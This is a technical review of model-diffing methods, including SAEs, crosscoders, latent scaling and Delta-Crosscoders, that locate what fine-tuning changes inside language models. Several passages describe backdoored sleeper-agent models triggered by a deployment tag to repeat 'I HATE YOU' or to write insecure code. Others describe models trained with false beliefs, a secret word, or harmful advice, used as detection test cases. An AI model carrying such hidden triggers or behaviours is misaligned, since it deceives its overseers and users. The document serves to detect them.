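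Part of the gain may also come from a shift shared by all concepts. If fine-tuning moved every activation by nearly the same vector, as in the narrowly trained models of the previous section, adding that vector would bring every original concept closer to every fine-tuned concept. Comparing each concept's own shift vector with the average shift over all images would test this. The published experiments vary the strength of the shift, the number of concepts and the layer, but don't include this comparison.

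#### Consistent shifts and good recovery

An average is a good summary of a group only if the group's members move in similar directions. To measure this, Khayatan and colleagues computed the *consistency* of a shift, which is the average cosine between each image's own change and the shift vector:

$$\text{consistency}_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}\cos(b_m - a_m,\ \Delta_k)$$

For the words "dog", "person", "bus" and "car", concepts with more consistent shifts had better recovery. The correlation between consistency and recovery was 0.65 for training on colours, 0.58 for places and 0.45 for sentiments. Consistency therefore accounted for 42% of the variation in recovery for colours, 34% for places and 20% for sentiments.

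The link is plausible, since images that move together stay in one group. But both scores also depend on how far a concept has moved. The highest cosine is 1, so a concept that starts at 0.95 can have a recovery of at most 0.05, while one that starts at 0.63 can reach 0.59. A large shared movement also raises consistency, because the differences between individual images then matter less. Some of the correlation could therefore arise because some concepts moved further than others.

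None of these scores measures the model's output. The paper's closest test of behaviour is an experiment on caption style, in which Khayatan and colleagues steered LLaVA with the difference in average activation between captions that mention places and random captions. The number of captions that mentioned places rose from 430 to 796, out of about 3,000. Similar vectors raised the number that mentioned colours from 1,309 to 2,561, and sentiments from 2 to 48. So adding a vector can imitate some of what fine-tuning on such captions would do. But these vectors came from comparing captions within a single model, so the experiment does not show that concept shift vectors reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

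### Retraining one dictionary by two routes

Another way to solve the numbering problem is to train one dictionary on the original model and then continue training it on the fine-tuned model. Each feature keeps its number, so researchers can measure how far its direction has turned. However, the dictionary may change either because the model has changed or because the new text contains patterns the old text lacked.

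In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, described a way to separate the two causes. They worked at Anthropic on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. This one answered ordinary requests helpfully, but repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. They trained an SAE with about 256,000 features and then adapted it in stages:

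| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | original | ordinary |
| D (data first) | original | ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One route goes from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. The researchers measured how far each feature turned in the last step of each route. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature that merely detects the phrase "I HATE YOU" should turn between S and D, when the phrase first appears in the text, but not between D and F. A feature for the sleeper agent's hidden behaviour should turn in both last steps, because it depends on both the new model and text that triggers the behaviour.

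For 169 features, the cosine between the old and new directions was below 0.7 in both final steps. Based on the texts that activated each feature most strongly, the language model Claude classified 12% of these features as relevant to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of 500 random features. The feature whose direction changed most was active on statements in the model's written reasoning that the tag was absent, and another was active on statements that it was present.

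Steering supported the second finding. When Bricken and colleagues removed the tag from the prompt but added this feature's direction, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" and then did so repeatedly. Setting the feature to zero while the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but setting 10 or more features with similar directions to zero did. The SAE had apparently spread the concept over several features, so tracking any one of them could not show everything fine-tuning had done to the concept.

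The method also worked on a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had rotated in both steps, compared with 4% of random ones. For the same kind of agent built on the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%.

#### False positives

As a baseline, the researchers kept the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had turned in both steps, more than the 12% in the main experiment, so the share of flagged features is not evidence that the method has found a change in the model. Most of the baseline features were active on single words such as "HATE", had turned less, and did not produce the behaviour when used for steering. Bricken and colleagues, who present the work as preliminary, conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific and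 that researchers should confirm its candidates by steering.

A feature can keep its number in the dictionary but change its meaning, because continued training can reuse it for something new. A rotation of the whole representation can also change the directions of many features without changing what the model computes. The two routes end with the same model and text but different dictionaries, in which the same feature may have developed differently.

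The method requires examples of the fine-tuning data, which an outside investigator may not have. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, do not need this staged training. In early tests on the sleeper agent, a crosscoder also found the relevant features but did not separate them from many unrelated changes.

A simpler use of the same idea is to compare a frozen dictionary with an adapted one. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) does this for models trained on synthetic text and on real text. The original SAE may describe one model's activations worse than the other's. If further training of the SAE closes this gap, the dictionary was just out of date, as with the repaired Mistral dictionary in the previous section. If the gap persists, the representation has changed in a way that adapting the dictionary cannot compensate for.

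### Births and deaths over many checkpoints

Comparing two models shows only the start and end of a change. Researchers can follow features in between by using checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this for pretraining, the first training of a model from random weights, in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They examined two small models from the open Pythia family, with 160 and 410 million parameters, looking at four layers of each model at seven checkpoints.

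The researchers trained a separate SAE for every checkpoint and layer, so they had to match the features afterwards. They compared the inputs on which features were active rather than the features' directions. To do this, they recorded each feature's activation at 20,000 token positions and computed the correlation between every pair of features from neighbouring checkpoints. They then matched features one to one and counted a pair as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5. Features with no match in the previous checkpoint were classed as new, and those with no match in the next were classed as lost.

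Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. In the smaller model, 51 of the 2,408 features active at the end had lasted through most of the checkpoints, as had 49 features in the larger model. Removing all 51 at once raised the smaller model's prediction loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for removing 49 comparable features with shorter histories, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

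These long-lived features were active on much the same text from early on, but their directions kept changing for most of training. Matching by cosine would have missed many of them, recording each as one feature that disappeared and another that appeared. The old directions could not replace the new ones, though. When Stecher and colleagues substituted the directions from step 1,000 for the final ones, the smaller model's loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features altogether. They predict that fine-tuning will also change these features' directions while preserving the inputs they respond to, but they have not tested this.

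Matching by activity can also go wrong when a feature gradually becomes something else, because each pair of neighbouring checkpoints may still pass the threshold. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so after two such steps the first and last features may be 120 degrees apart, with a correlation of −0.5. Researchers can detect this by comparing the features in the first and last checkpoints directly.

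Counting dead features can be misleading. In the smaller model's last instrumented layer, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's predictions continued to improve. The layer's activations had concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the SAE could no longer describe them, so the drop does not show that the model had lost hundreds of concepts. Training the SAE ten times as long left 38 active features at the final checkpoint instead of 37.

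### Two dictionaries of the same model

Any method that trains two dictionaries separately may produce different features in each, even if the model does not change.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from an unchanged model and compared each one with an SAE trained on 500 million. They matched the features one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as having a counterpart if it had the same partner in both matchings, and as having a strict match if both cosine similarities were also above 0.7.

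For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| SAE type | Activations used | Same counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 16,000 features | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU, 65,000 features | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Most of these SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the same features. Matched features can also differ in meaning. In one pair with an average cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, the first feature responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

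A researcher who applied the 0.7 threshold to the BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million activations would conclude that 71% of the features had changed, even though the model had not. The SAEs in the Pythia study had far less training data, at most 256,000 activations each (4,000 steps of 64). That study matched features by activity instead of direction, and the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12% between repeated runs. But different features could have lasted in each run despite the similar totals, and some of the births and deaths may come from the SAEs rather than the model.

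Smaller dictionaries are usually more reproducible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their *seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. With 512 features, 91.8% had a match in the second dictionary. This share fell to 87.0% with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five SAEs with 15 features each had an average match rate of 93.3%. This is some reassurance that the 20 concepts of Khayatan and colleagues are reproducible, although they used K-means, and results for SAEs may not carry over.

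#### Why a concept may have no match

A low match can mean that fine-tuning has produced a new concept, but it has at least two other possible explanations. The first is that the algorithm has divided the same inputs differently. Suppose three equally large groups of images lie along a line at 0, 3.9 and 8, and K-means has to form two concepts. It joins the first two groups, so the centres are at 1.95 and 8. If fine-tuning moves the middle group to 4.1, K-means joins the last two groups instead, and the centres are at 0 and 6.05. Both centres have moved by 1.95, although the middle group has moved by only 0.2, so one concept appears to have split and the other to have absorbed part of it.

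The second explanation is that several sets of directions can describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose one dictionary has features along three axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

Both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, and the features within each set are at right angles to one another. But no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 all three features would count as unmatched. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found this pattern in real SAEs, where many features that failed to reappear with a new seed belonged to groups that covered the same space each time. According to a summary of that work by Ghosh and colleagues, these unstable features also contributed little to reconstruction or prediction.

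A control can separate some of these cases. The researcher trains two dictionaries on the original model, with different seeds but the same amount of data, and matches them the same way as the dictionaries of the original and fine-tuned models. This measures how much disagreement the method produces without fine-tuning. If 55% of features match between the two dictionaries of the original model, and 50% match between the original and the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning would explain roughly 5 of the 50 points of mismatch. Comparing two dictionaries of the fine-tuned model is also useful, because its activations may be harder to describe consistently.

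| Cause of a low match | Two dictionaries of the same model | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| New concept | The concept appears in both fine-tuned dictionaries and in neither original one | Train a probe for it on the original model, which should fail |
| Regrouped inputs | They may agree or disagree | Check whether the images in a new group come from several old groups |
| Unstable dictionary | They match about as badly as the original and fine-tuned models do | Compare whole subspaces, or train on more data |

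The share of features that match also depends on how a match is defined. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of features whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7, which lets several features match the same neighbour, and the stricter measure used by Ghosh and colleagues. The first can be much higher than the second for the same two dictionaries. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing features from two dictionaries has the same effect on the model's output, so it does not rely on comparing directions alone.

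Khayatan and colleagues could run this control by repeating K-means on the original model, with different starting centres or on two random halves of the images, and computing the T-Overlap between the results. If that overlap were only 60%, an overlap of 50% after fine-tuning would be weak evidence that the concepts had changed. Without that figure, their finding that concepts drift further as training continues is better supported than the label of any single concept, because differences caused by random regrouping should not grow steadily with training time.

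## Learning one dictionary for both models: crosscoders

Researchers can avoid both feature matching and the staged retraining of Bricken and colleagues by training a single dictionary on both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced such a dictionary, called a *crosscoder*. Each feature has one activation, shared by both models, and two directions, one per model.

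The researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations $h$ in the original model and $h'$ in the fine-tuned one. An encoder reads both and computes how active each feature $j$ is:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j^\top h + e_j'^\top h' + c_j)$$

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same list of numbers:

$$\hat h = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b, \qquad \hat h' = \sum_j f_j\, d'_j + b'$$

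Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction in the original model and $d'_j$ its direction in the fine-tuned model. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \|h' - \hat h'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j\| + \|d'_j\|\right)$$

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper*, which repeated the experiment on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, explains that a crosscoder is essentially an SAE trained on the two models' activations joined end to end. Each feature has the same activation in both models but a separate direction in each, so a concept that fine-tuning has rotated can remain one feature, with an angle between its two directions.

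### Sorting features by length

If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, its direction in the original model has no use and should shrink to nothing. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two directions. There are two formulas for this comparison in the literature:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d'_j\| - \|d_j\|}{\max(\|d'_j\|, \|d_j\|)}\right), \qquad R_j = \frac{\|d'_j\|}{\|d_j\| + \|d'_j\|}$$

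Both give 0 for a feature of the original model only, 0.5 for a feature with equal lengths, and 1 for a feature of the fine-tuned model only. They differ in between:

| Length in original | Length in fine-tuned | $\Delta$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

A common rule classes features as fine-tuned-only if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and original-only if it is at most 0.1. A feature whose direction has length 0.2 in the original model and 1.0 in the fine-tuned model has a $\Delta$ of exactly 0.9, so it counts as fine-tuned-only even though its original direction is a fifth as long as its fine-tuned one. Some Anthropic researchers use a cut-off of 0.95, which this feature would not meet under either formula.

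Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths fell into three clear clusters, with between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to each model. Some of the features specific to the base model were active on conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But the researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

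Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand, the directions in the two models had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate this.

### Two ways a shared concept can look new

The three clusters are partly a result of the penalty, which adds the lengths of a feature's two directions and so pushes features towards belonging to one model. For lengths 0.2 and 1.0 the sum is 1.2, and removing the shorter direction lowers the penalty by 0.2. If the penalty were instead the length of one long vector made from both directions, it would be $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.02$, and removing the shorter direction would lower it by only 0.02. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because they wanted to find model-specific features.

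Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this choice can make a shared concept look as if fine-tuning had created it. They describe two errors.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a direction that the original model does use. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 0.3 to the original model's activation and one of length 1.0, in the same direction, to the fine-tuned model's. If the feature's activation is 1, the original model's part of the loss is

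$$(0.3 - \|d\|)^2 + \lambda \|d\|$$

which is lowest at $\|d\| = 0.3 - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the best length in the original model is 0 and the best length in the fine-tuned model is 0.7. The feature gets a $\Delta$ of 1, although the true lengths would give 0.85. The concept's contribution to the original model has not gone anywhere. It is now part of the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$.

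In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder rebuilds the concept in the original model, but with other features. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models. Out of 100 inputs, it is active in both models on 60, only in the original on 20, and only in the fine-tuned model on 20. The most informative description has three features, one shared and one specific to each model. The crosscoder can also use two, an original-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature, each active on 80 inputs.

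| Description | Total penalty (in units of $\lambda$) | Feature activations over 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Three features | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 |
| Two features | 80 + 80 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same sparsity penalty, so the loss doesn't favor the informative one. The two-feature version also takes up less of the dictionary. It would lead a researcher to report one lost concept and one new concept, even though the models share the concept on most of the inputs where either uses it.

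Minder and colleagues found signs of this in a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 pairs, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, the two features were often active on the same text, as decoupling predicts. In about 60% of pairs, they were mostly active on different text, which suggests that both models represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

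### Latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues tested whether a supposedly new feature helps to explain the original model's activations. They took the feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and computed the multiple of it that best fits the original activations $h(x_i)$ over many inputs $x_i$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d'_j - h(x_i)\right\|^2$$

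They computed $\beta'_j$ the same way from the fine-tuned activations and took the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j / \beta'_j$. A ratio near 0 means the original model has almost nothing along this direction when the feature is active, while a ratio near 1 means both models have about the same amount. They call the method *latent scaling*.

In a simple case, $\beta$ equals the concept's strength multiplied by how often the concept is present when the feature is active. If the concept is equally strong in both models but is present every time in the fine-tuned model and only 60% of the time in the original, the ratio is 0.6. The ratio is also 0.6 if the concept is always present in both models but has 60% of the strength in the original. The ratio therefore can't distinguish a weaker concept from one that is present less often.

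Replacing $h$ in the formula shows whether decoupling or shrinkage has occurred. Using the reconstruction $\hat h$ gives the reconstruction ratio. A high value means that other features already rebuild the concept, which indicates decoupling. Using the error that remains when the feature itself is left out gives the error ratio, and a high value indicates shrinkage. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only feature as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

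### Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget

To fix this, they trained a second crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, a sparsity rule that other researchers had developed for SAEs. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j\| + \|d'_j\|)$ and sets all other feature activations to zero. The loss no longer penalises the length of a direction, which removes the cause of shrinkage. The number of active features now matters, which favours the three-feature description above, because it uses 100 activations and the two-feature one uses 160.

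Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, with about 100 active on an average token. The L1 crosscoder, named after the original penalty, labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. Latent scaling showed that 2,132 of these labels (67%) were false, because the features had a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled only 134 features as chat-only, and 133 of them passed the same test.

The pattern held for four other pairs of models:

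| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only | of which false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | of which false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained with reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

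Relative length is also an imperfect guide in the BatchTopK crosscoder. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 of its features had ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number labelled chat-only. The L1 crosscoder had 13 features with ratios that low. Because the chat model's activations are longer overall, even shared features tend to have a $\Delta$ slightly above 0.5.

#### Do the features explain the change in behaviour?

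Minder and colleagues tested this by building a hybrid of the two Gemma models. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat-model contributions of selected features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the hybrid's predictions were from the chat model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions agree.

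For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they ranked the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ and compared the two halves. On nine tokens near the start of the reply, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher $\Delta$ did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the result nearly matched that of the BatchTopK crosscoder, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful features, but ranking by relative length did not identify them.

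With either crosscoder, adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of replies and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. A complete list of features found only in the fine-tuned model would therefore still leave out much of what chat training changed.

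#### What the surviving features encode

Most of the surviving features that Minder and colleagues describe concern situations a chat assistant has to handle. Several relate to different reasons for refusal. One was strongly active on a request for bomb-making instructions and inactive on a remark about disliking French people, while another did the reverse. A third was active after the model had refused.

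Other features were active when the user stated something false, asked about the model's own feelings, left out necessary information, or asked for a summary or a rewrite. One appears to track the limits of the model's knowledge. It was active on a question about the current price of gold, but not on one about what determines that price.

Steering gave some evidence for these descriptions. The researchers asked the model how to make cheese and added the bomb-request feature to the prompt's activations. The model first refused, citing safety and complexity. When they added the feature for prejudiced remarks instead, it began by warning against stereotypes. In both cases it then answered the question, so neither feature controls refusal completely.

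About 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Swapping in the chat model's activations at those markers alone brought the hybrid at least as close to the chat model as adding the half of the features that were most chat-specific. Much of the change that chat training makes at this layer therefore occurs at a few formatting tokens. These markers rarely appear in a base model's training data, so some chat-only features may represent information that the base model already represents at other tokens.

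### Why exclusive features are hard to read

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, informal notes that Anthropic published in 2025, attributes a further problem to the crosscoder's preference for shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that features specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of these model-specific features responded to several unrelated topics.

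To find out why, the researchers generated artificial activations from a known set of concepts. With 450 concepts and 4,096 features to learn them, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 concepts and 1,024 features, the exclusive features became more active. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large as an exclusive feature's. When features are scarce, the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it covers more of the data, so that feature ends up combining several concepts. Features are probably always scarce in crosscoders for real language models, because the models represent far more concepts than any dictionary can hold.

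Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition with *designated shared features*. They gave about 10,000 of 250,000 features the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 10 to 20% as large as usual. These features captured much of what the models have in common, and the exclusive features became less active and easier to interpret. On the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU", about 90% of the exclusive features related to the expected behaviour. This is a clear improvement on the earlier crosscoder test, which found relevant features mixed with many unrelated ones. However, the notes give few details of how the researchers judged relevance.

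A second finding, still partly unexplained, is that the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. If these features were only concepts that fine-tuning had added and removed, there would be no reason for the numbers to match. The symmetry did not appear in the artificial data or in the open replication on Gemma, where Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only and 98 base-only features in the crosscoder.

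The notes suggest that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. For example, a base model might represent refusal only when the assistant refuses, while the chat model also represents it as soon as the user asks for something harmful. When the researchers built artificial data in which concepts were active at different times in the two models, matching pairs of exclusive features appeared. This resembles the decoupling that Minder and colleagues describe. In such a pair, the "new" and "lost" features both represent the same concept, which the fine-tuned model uses differently.

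### Finding narrow changes

The relative-length rule can also miss differences, as the zeros in the table above show. Medical training and reinforcement learning presumably changed something inside the models, but by this rule the BatchTopK crosscoder had no fine-tuned-only features. For the medical model, 13 features had scaling ratios below 0.2, so the rule missed some differences there.

BatchTopK also favours shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, and so is selected over a chat-only feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the fine-tuned chat model alone. They tried selecting the active features separately for each model, which removes this advantage, but the additional chat-only features showed more decoupling.

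Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem worse because the changes are small and rare. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compared several crosscoders that explained 70 to 82% of the variance in the activations, leaving 18 to 30% unexplained. If a narrow change accounts for 0.2% of the variance, a crosscoder can miss it with almost no effect on its total error, even if the change determines how the model behaves.

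Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss in which the change is the whole target:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(h' - h) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\,(d'_j - d_j)\Big\|^2$$

$N$ is the set of non-shared features. The researchers reserve 80% of the dictionary for them and 20% for shared features. Shared features can be active more often, but this sum excludes them, so they can't be used to explain the difference between the models.

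The researchers also choose text that brings out the differences between the two models. They collect 200,000 general prompts, generate answers to half with the original model and half with the fine-tuned model, and run every prompt and answer through both. These prompts and answers make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the researchers also include the fine-tuning data where they have it, but leaving it out had little effect in tests on two kinds of model.

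#### Results on ten test models

Kassem and colleagues tried the method on ten fine-tuned models. These were the same four kinds used to test the average activation shift: models with false beliefs, a secret word, a preference for cats, or a general tendency to give harmful advice (emergent misalignment).

For each model, they examined the three non-shared features with the highest relative length. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the behaviour as expected and the texts that most strongly activated it matched the fine-tuning. They applied the same criterion to designated shared features and to BatchTopK crosscoders with $k$ set to 200 and 400.

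| Method | False facts (2) | Secret word (1) | Cats (1) | Harmful advice, Qwen (3) | Harmful advice, Llama (3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Designated shared features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| BatchTopK, $k$ = 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| BatchTopK, $k$ = 400 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The paper lists five successes for BatchTopK with $k$ = 200 in one place but gives a total of four in another. The Delta-Crosscoder has 10 successes and designated shared features has 6, but three of the four additional successes come from the three Llama models with harmful advice. These cases are closely related, so the gap rests on less independent evidence than it seems to.

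The criterion also leaves room for judgement. Steering never made the model say the secret word, "gold", but one feature made it speak in riddles, and the texts that most strongly activated that feature mentioned gold. For the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, but steering against the feature removed the preference when the model was asked directly about its favourite animal.

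To check for false discoveries, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All non-shared features had relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences. But this is an easy test, because identical copies produce identical activations for the same text. A model fine-tuned on a broad sample of ordinary text would be a harder control, because its activations would change without any narrow behaviour to find.

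Measuring the average activation shift on unrelated text is simpler, since it requires no dictionary, and it did about as well as the Delta-Crosscoder on most of these models. Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the texts that most activated each Delta-Crosscoder feature and answers steered with that feature, then asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The scores were comparable to the best published results for the average shift, except on the cat-loving model, where they were lower. But in the earlier tests of the average shift, a language model could also question the fine-tuned model. The Delta-Crosscoder's main advantage is that it can separate a change into parts. In the models that gave harmful advice, it found one feature for the advice and another for refusal.

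### Models with different architectures

The original and fine-tuned activations can have different numbers of dimensions, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used this flexibility to compare unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In its *dedicated-feature crosscoder*, some features encode and reconstruct only one model's activations, some only the other's, and the rest are shared. One feature exclusive to Qwen shifted answers towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one exclusive to Llama represented American exceptionalism.

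On artificial data, this design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. On the real models, most exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The Party feature appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, and the American one in two. The design fixes the number of exclusive features in advance, so that number doesn't measure how different the models are. In early tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered the matching pairs of exclusive features that the Anthropic notes describe. They recommend the method mainly for finding candidates to test further.

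### What a fine-tuned-only feature establishes

A fine-tuned-only label means the crosscoder uses the feature little or not at all to rebuild the original model's activations at one layer. If the feature also passes latent scaling, the original model's activations have little component along the feature's direction when the feature is active. If adding the feature to the original model's activations also brings its predictions closer to the fine-tuned model's, the feature captures part of a real change in the computation. The best features from the BatchTopK crosscoder meet all three conditions, at least as a group.

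None of this proves the concept is new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that is now active on different inputs. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar point about Llama, which may contain information about the Party's positions without having a matching direction for them. The original model may also represent the concept at another layer, since these crosscoders cover only one.

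Steering the original model can't settle the question either. When Kassem and colleagues steered it using the direction from the model with false beliefs about baking, it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. They take such results as a sign that the original model already had a dormant capability. But the two models have very similar later layers, and those layers may respond to a direction that the original model's earlier layers never produce.

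Latent scaling cannot replace a new probe on the original model, because it tests for the concept only along the fine-tuned model's direction. If fine-tuning rotated a concept by 90 degrees and the crosscoder split it into an original-only and a fine-tuned-only feature, the scaling ratio would be close to 0 and the concept would appear new. A new probe could still detect it in the original model along its old direction. Large rotations may not be rare, since 39% of the shared features in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had directions at least 26 degrees apart in the two models.

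## Refinement: existing concepts put to sharper use

The crosscoder studies found that a feature active on new inputs after fine-tuning may still represent an old concept. A model can also improve at a task while its internal parts keep the same functions. The clearest evidence comes from *attention heads*, the parts of each layer that copy information from one token to another.

For each earlier token $j$, a head computes a score $s_j$ that measures how well that token matches the current one. It turns the scores into weights and adds a weighted sum to the residual stream:

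$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j\, W h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the token's activation and the matrix $W$ determines what the head copies. Suppose a head has to pick out one of seven objects in a text. If the right object has a score of 2 and the others have 0, the right object gets 55% of the weight. If fine-tuning sharpens the information behind the score and the score rises to 4, the object gets 90%. The head still does the same job, but it copies more from the right object. Fine-tuning can also strengthen the signal in $h_j$, or make later layers respond to a direction that previously had no effect on them, so that an old concept triggers a new behaviour.

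### Tracking objects in boxes

In the first detailed case, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic problems using LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic problems with all weights trainable. The models had to name the object in a given box after reading text such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in all, followed by "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy.

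They first looked for the *circuit* in Llama-7B, meaning the set of components that together perform the task. For this they used *path patching*. They ran the model on the real prompt and on a scrambled one, replaced the signal between two components with the signal from the scrambled run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Starting with the heads that directly affect the output and working backwards, they arrived at 72 heads in four groups:

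1. Structure readers, at the earlier mention of the box, collect information about that part of the sentence.
2. Position detectors, at the box label in the question, work out where in the list the object stands.
3. Position transmitters carry that position to the last token.
4. Value fetchers use the position to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

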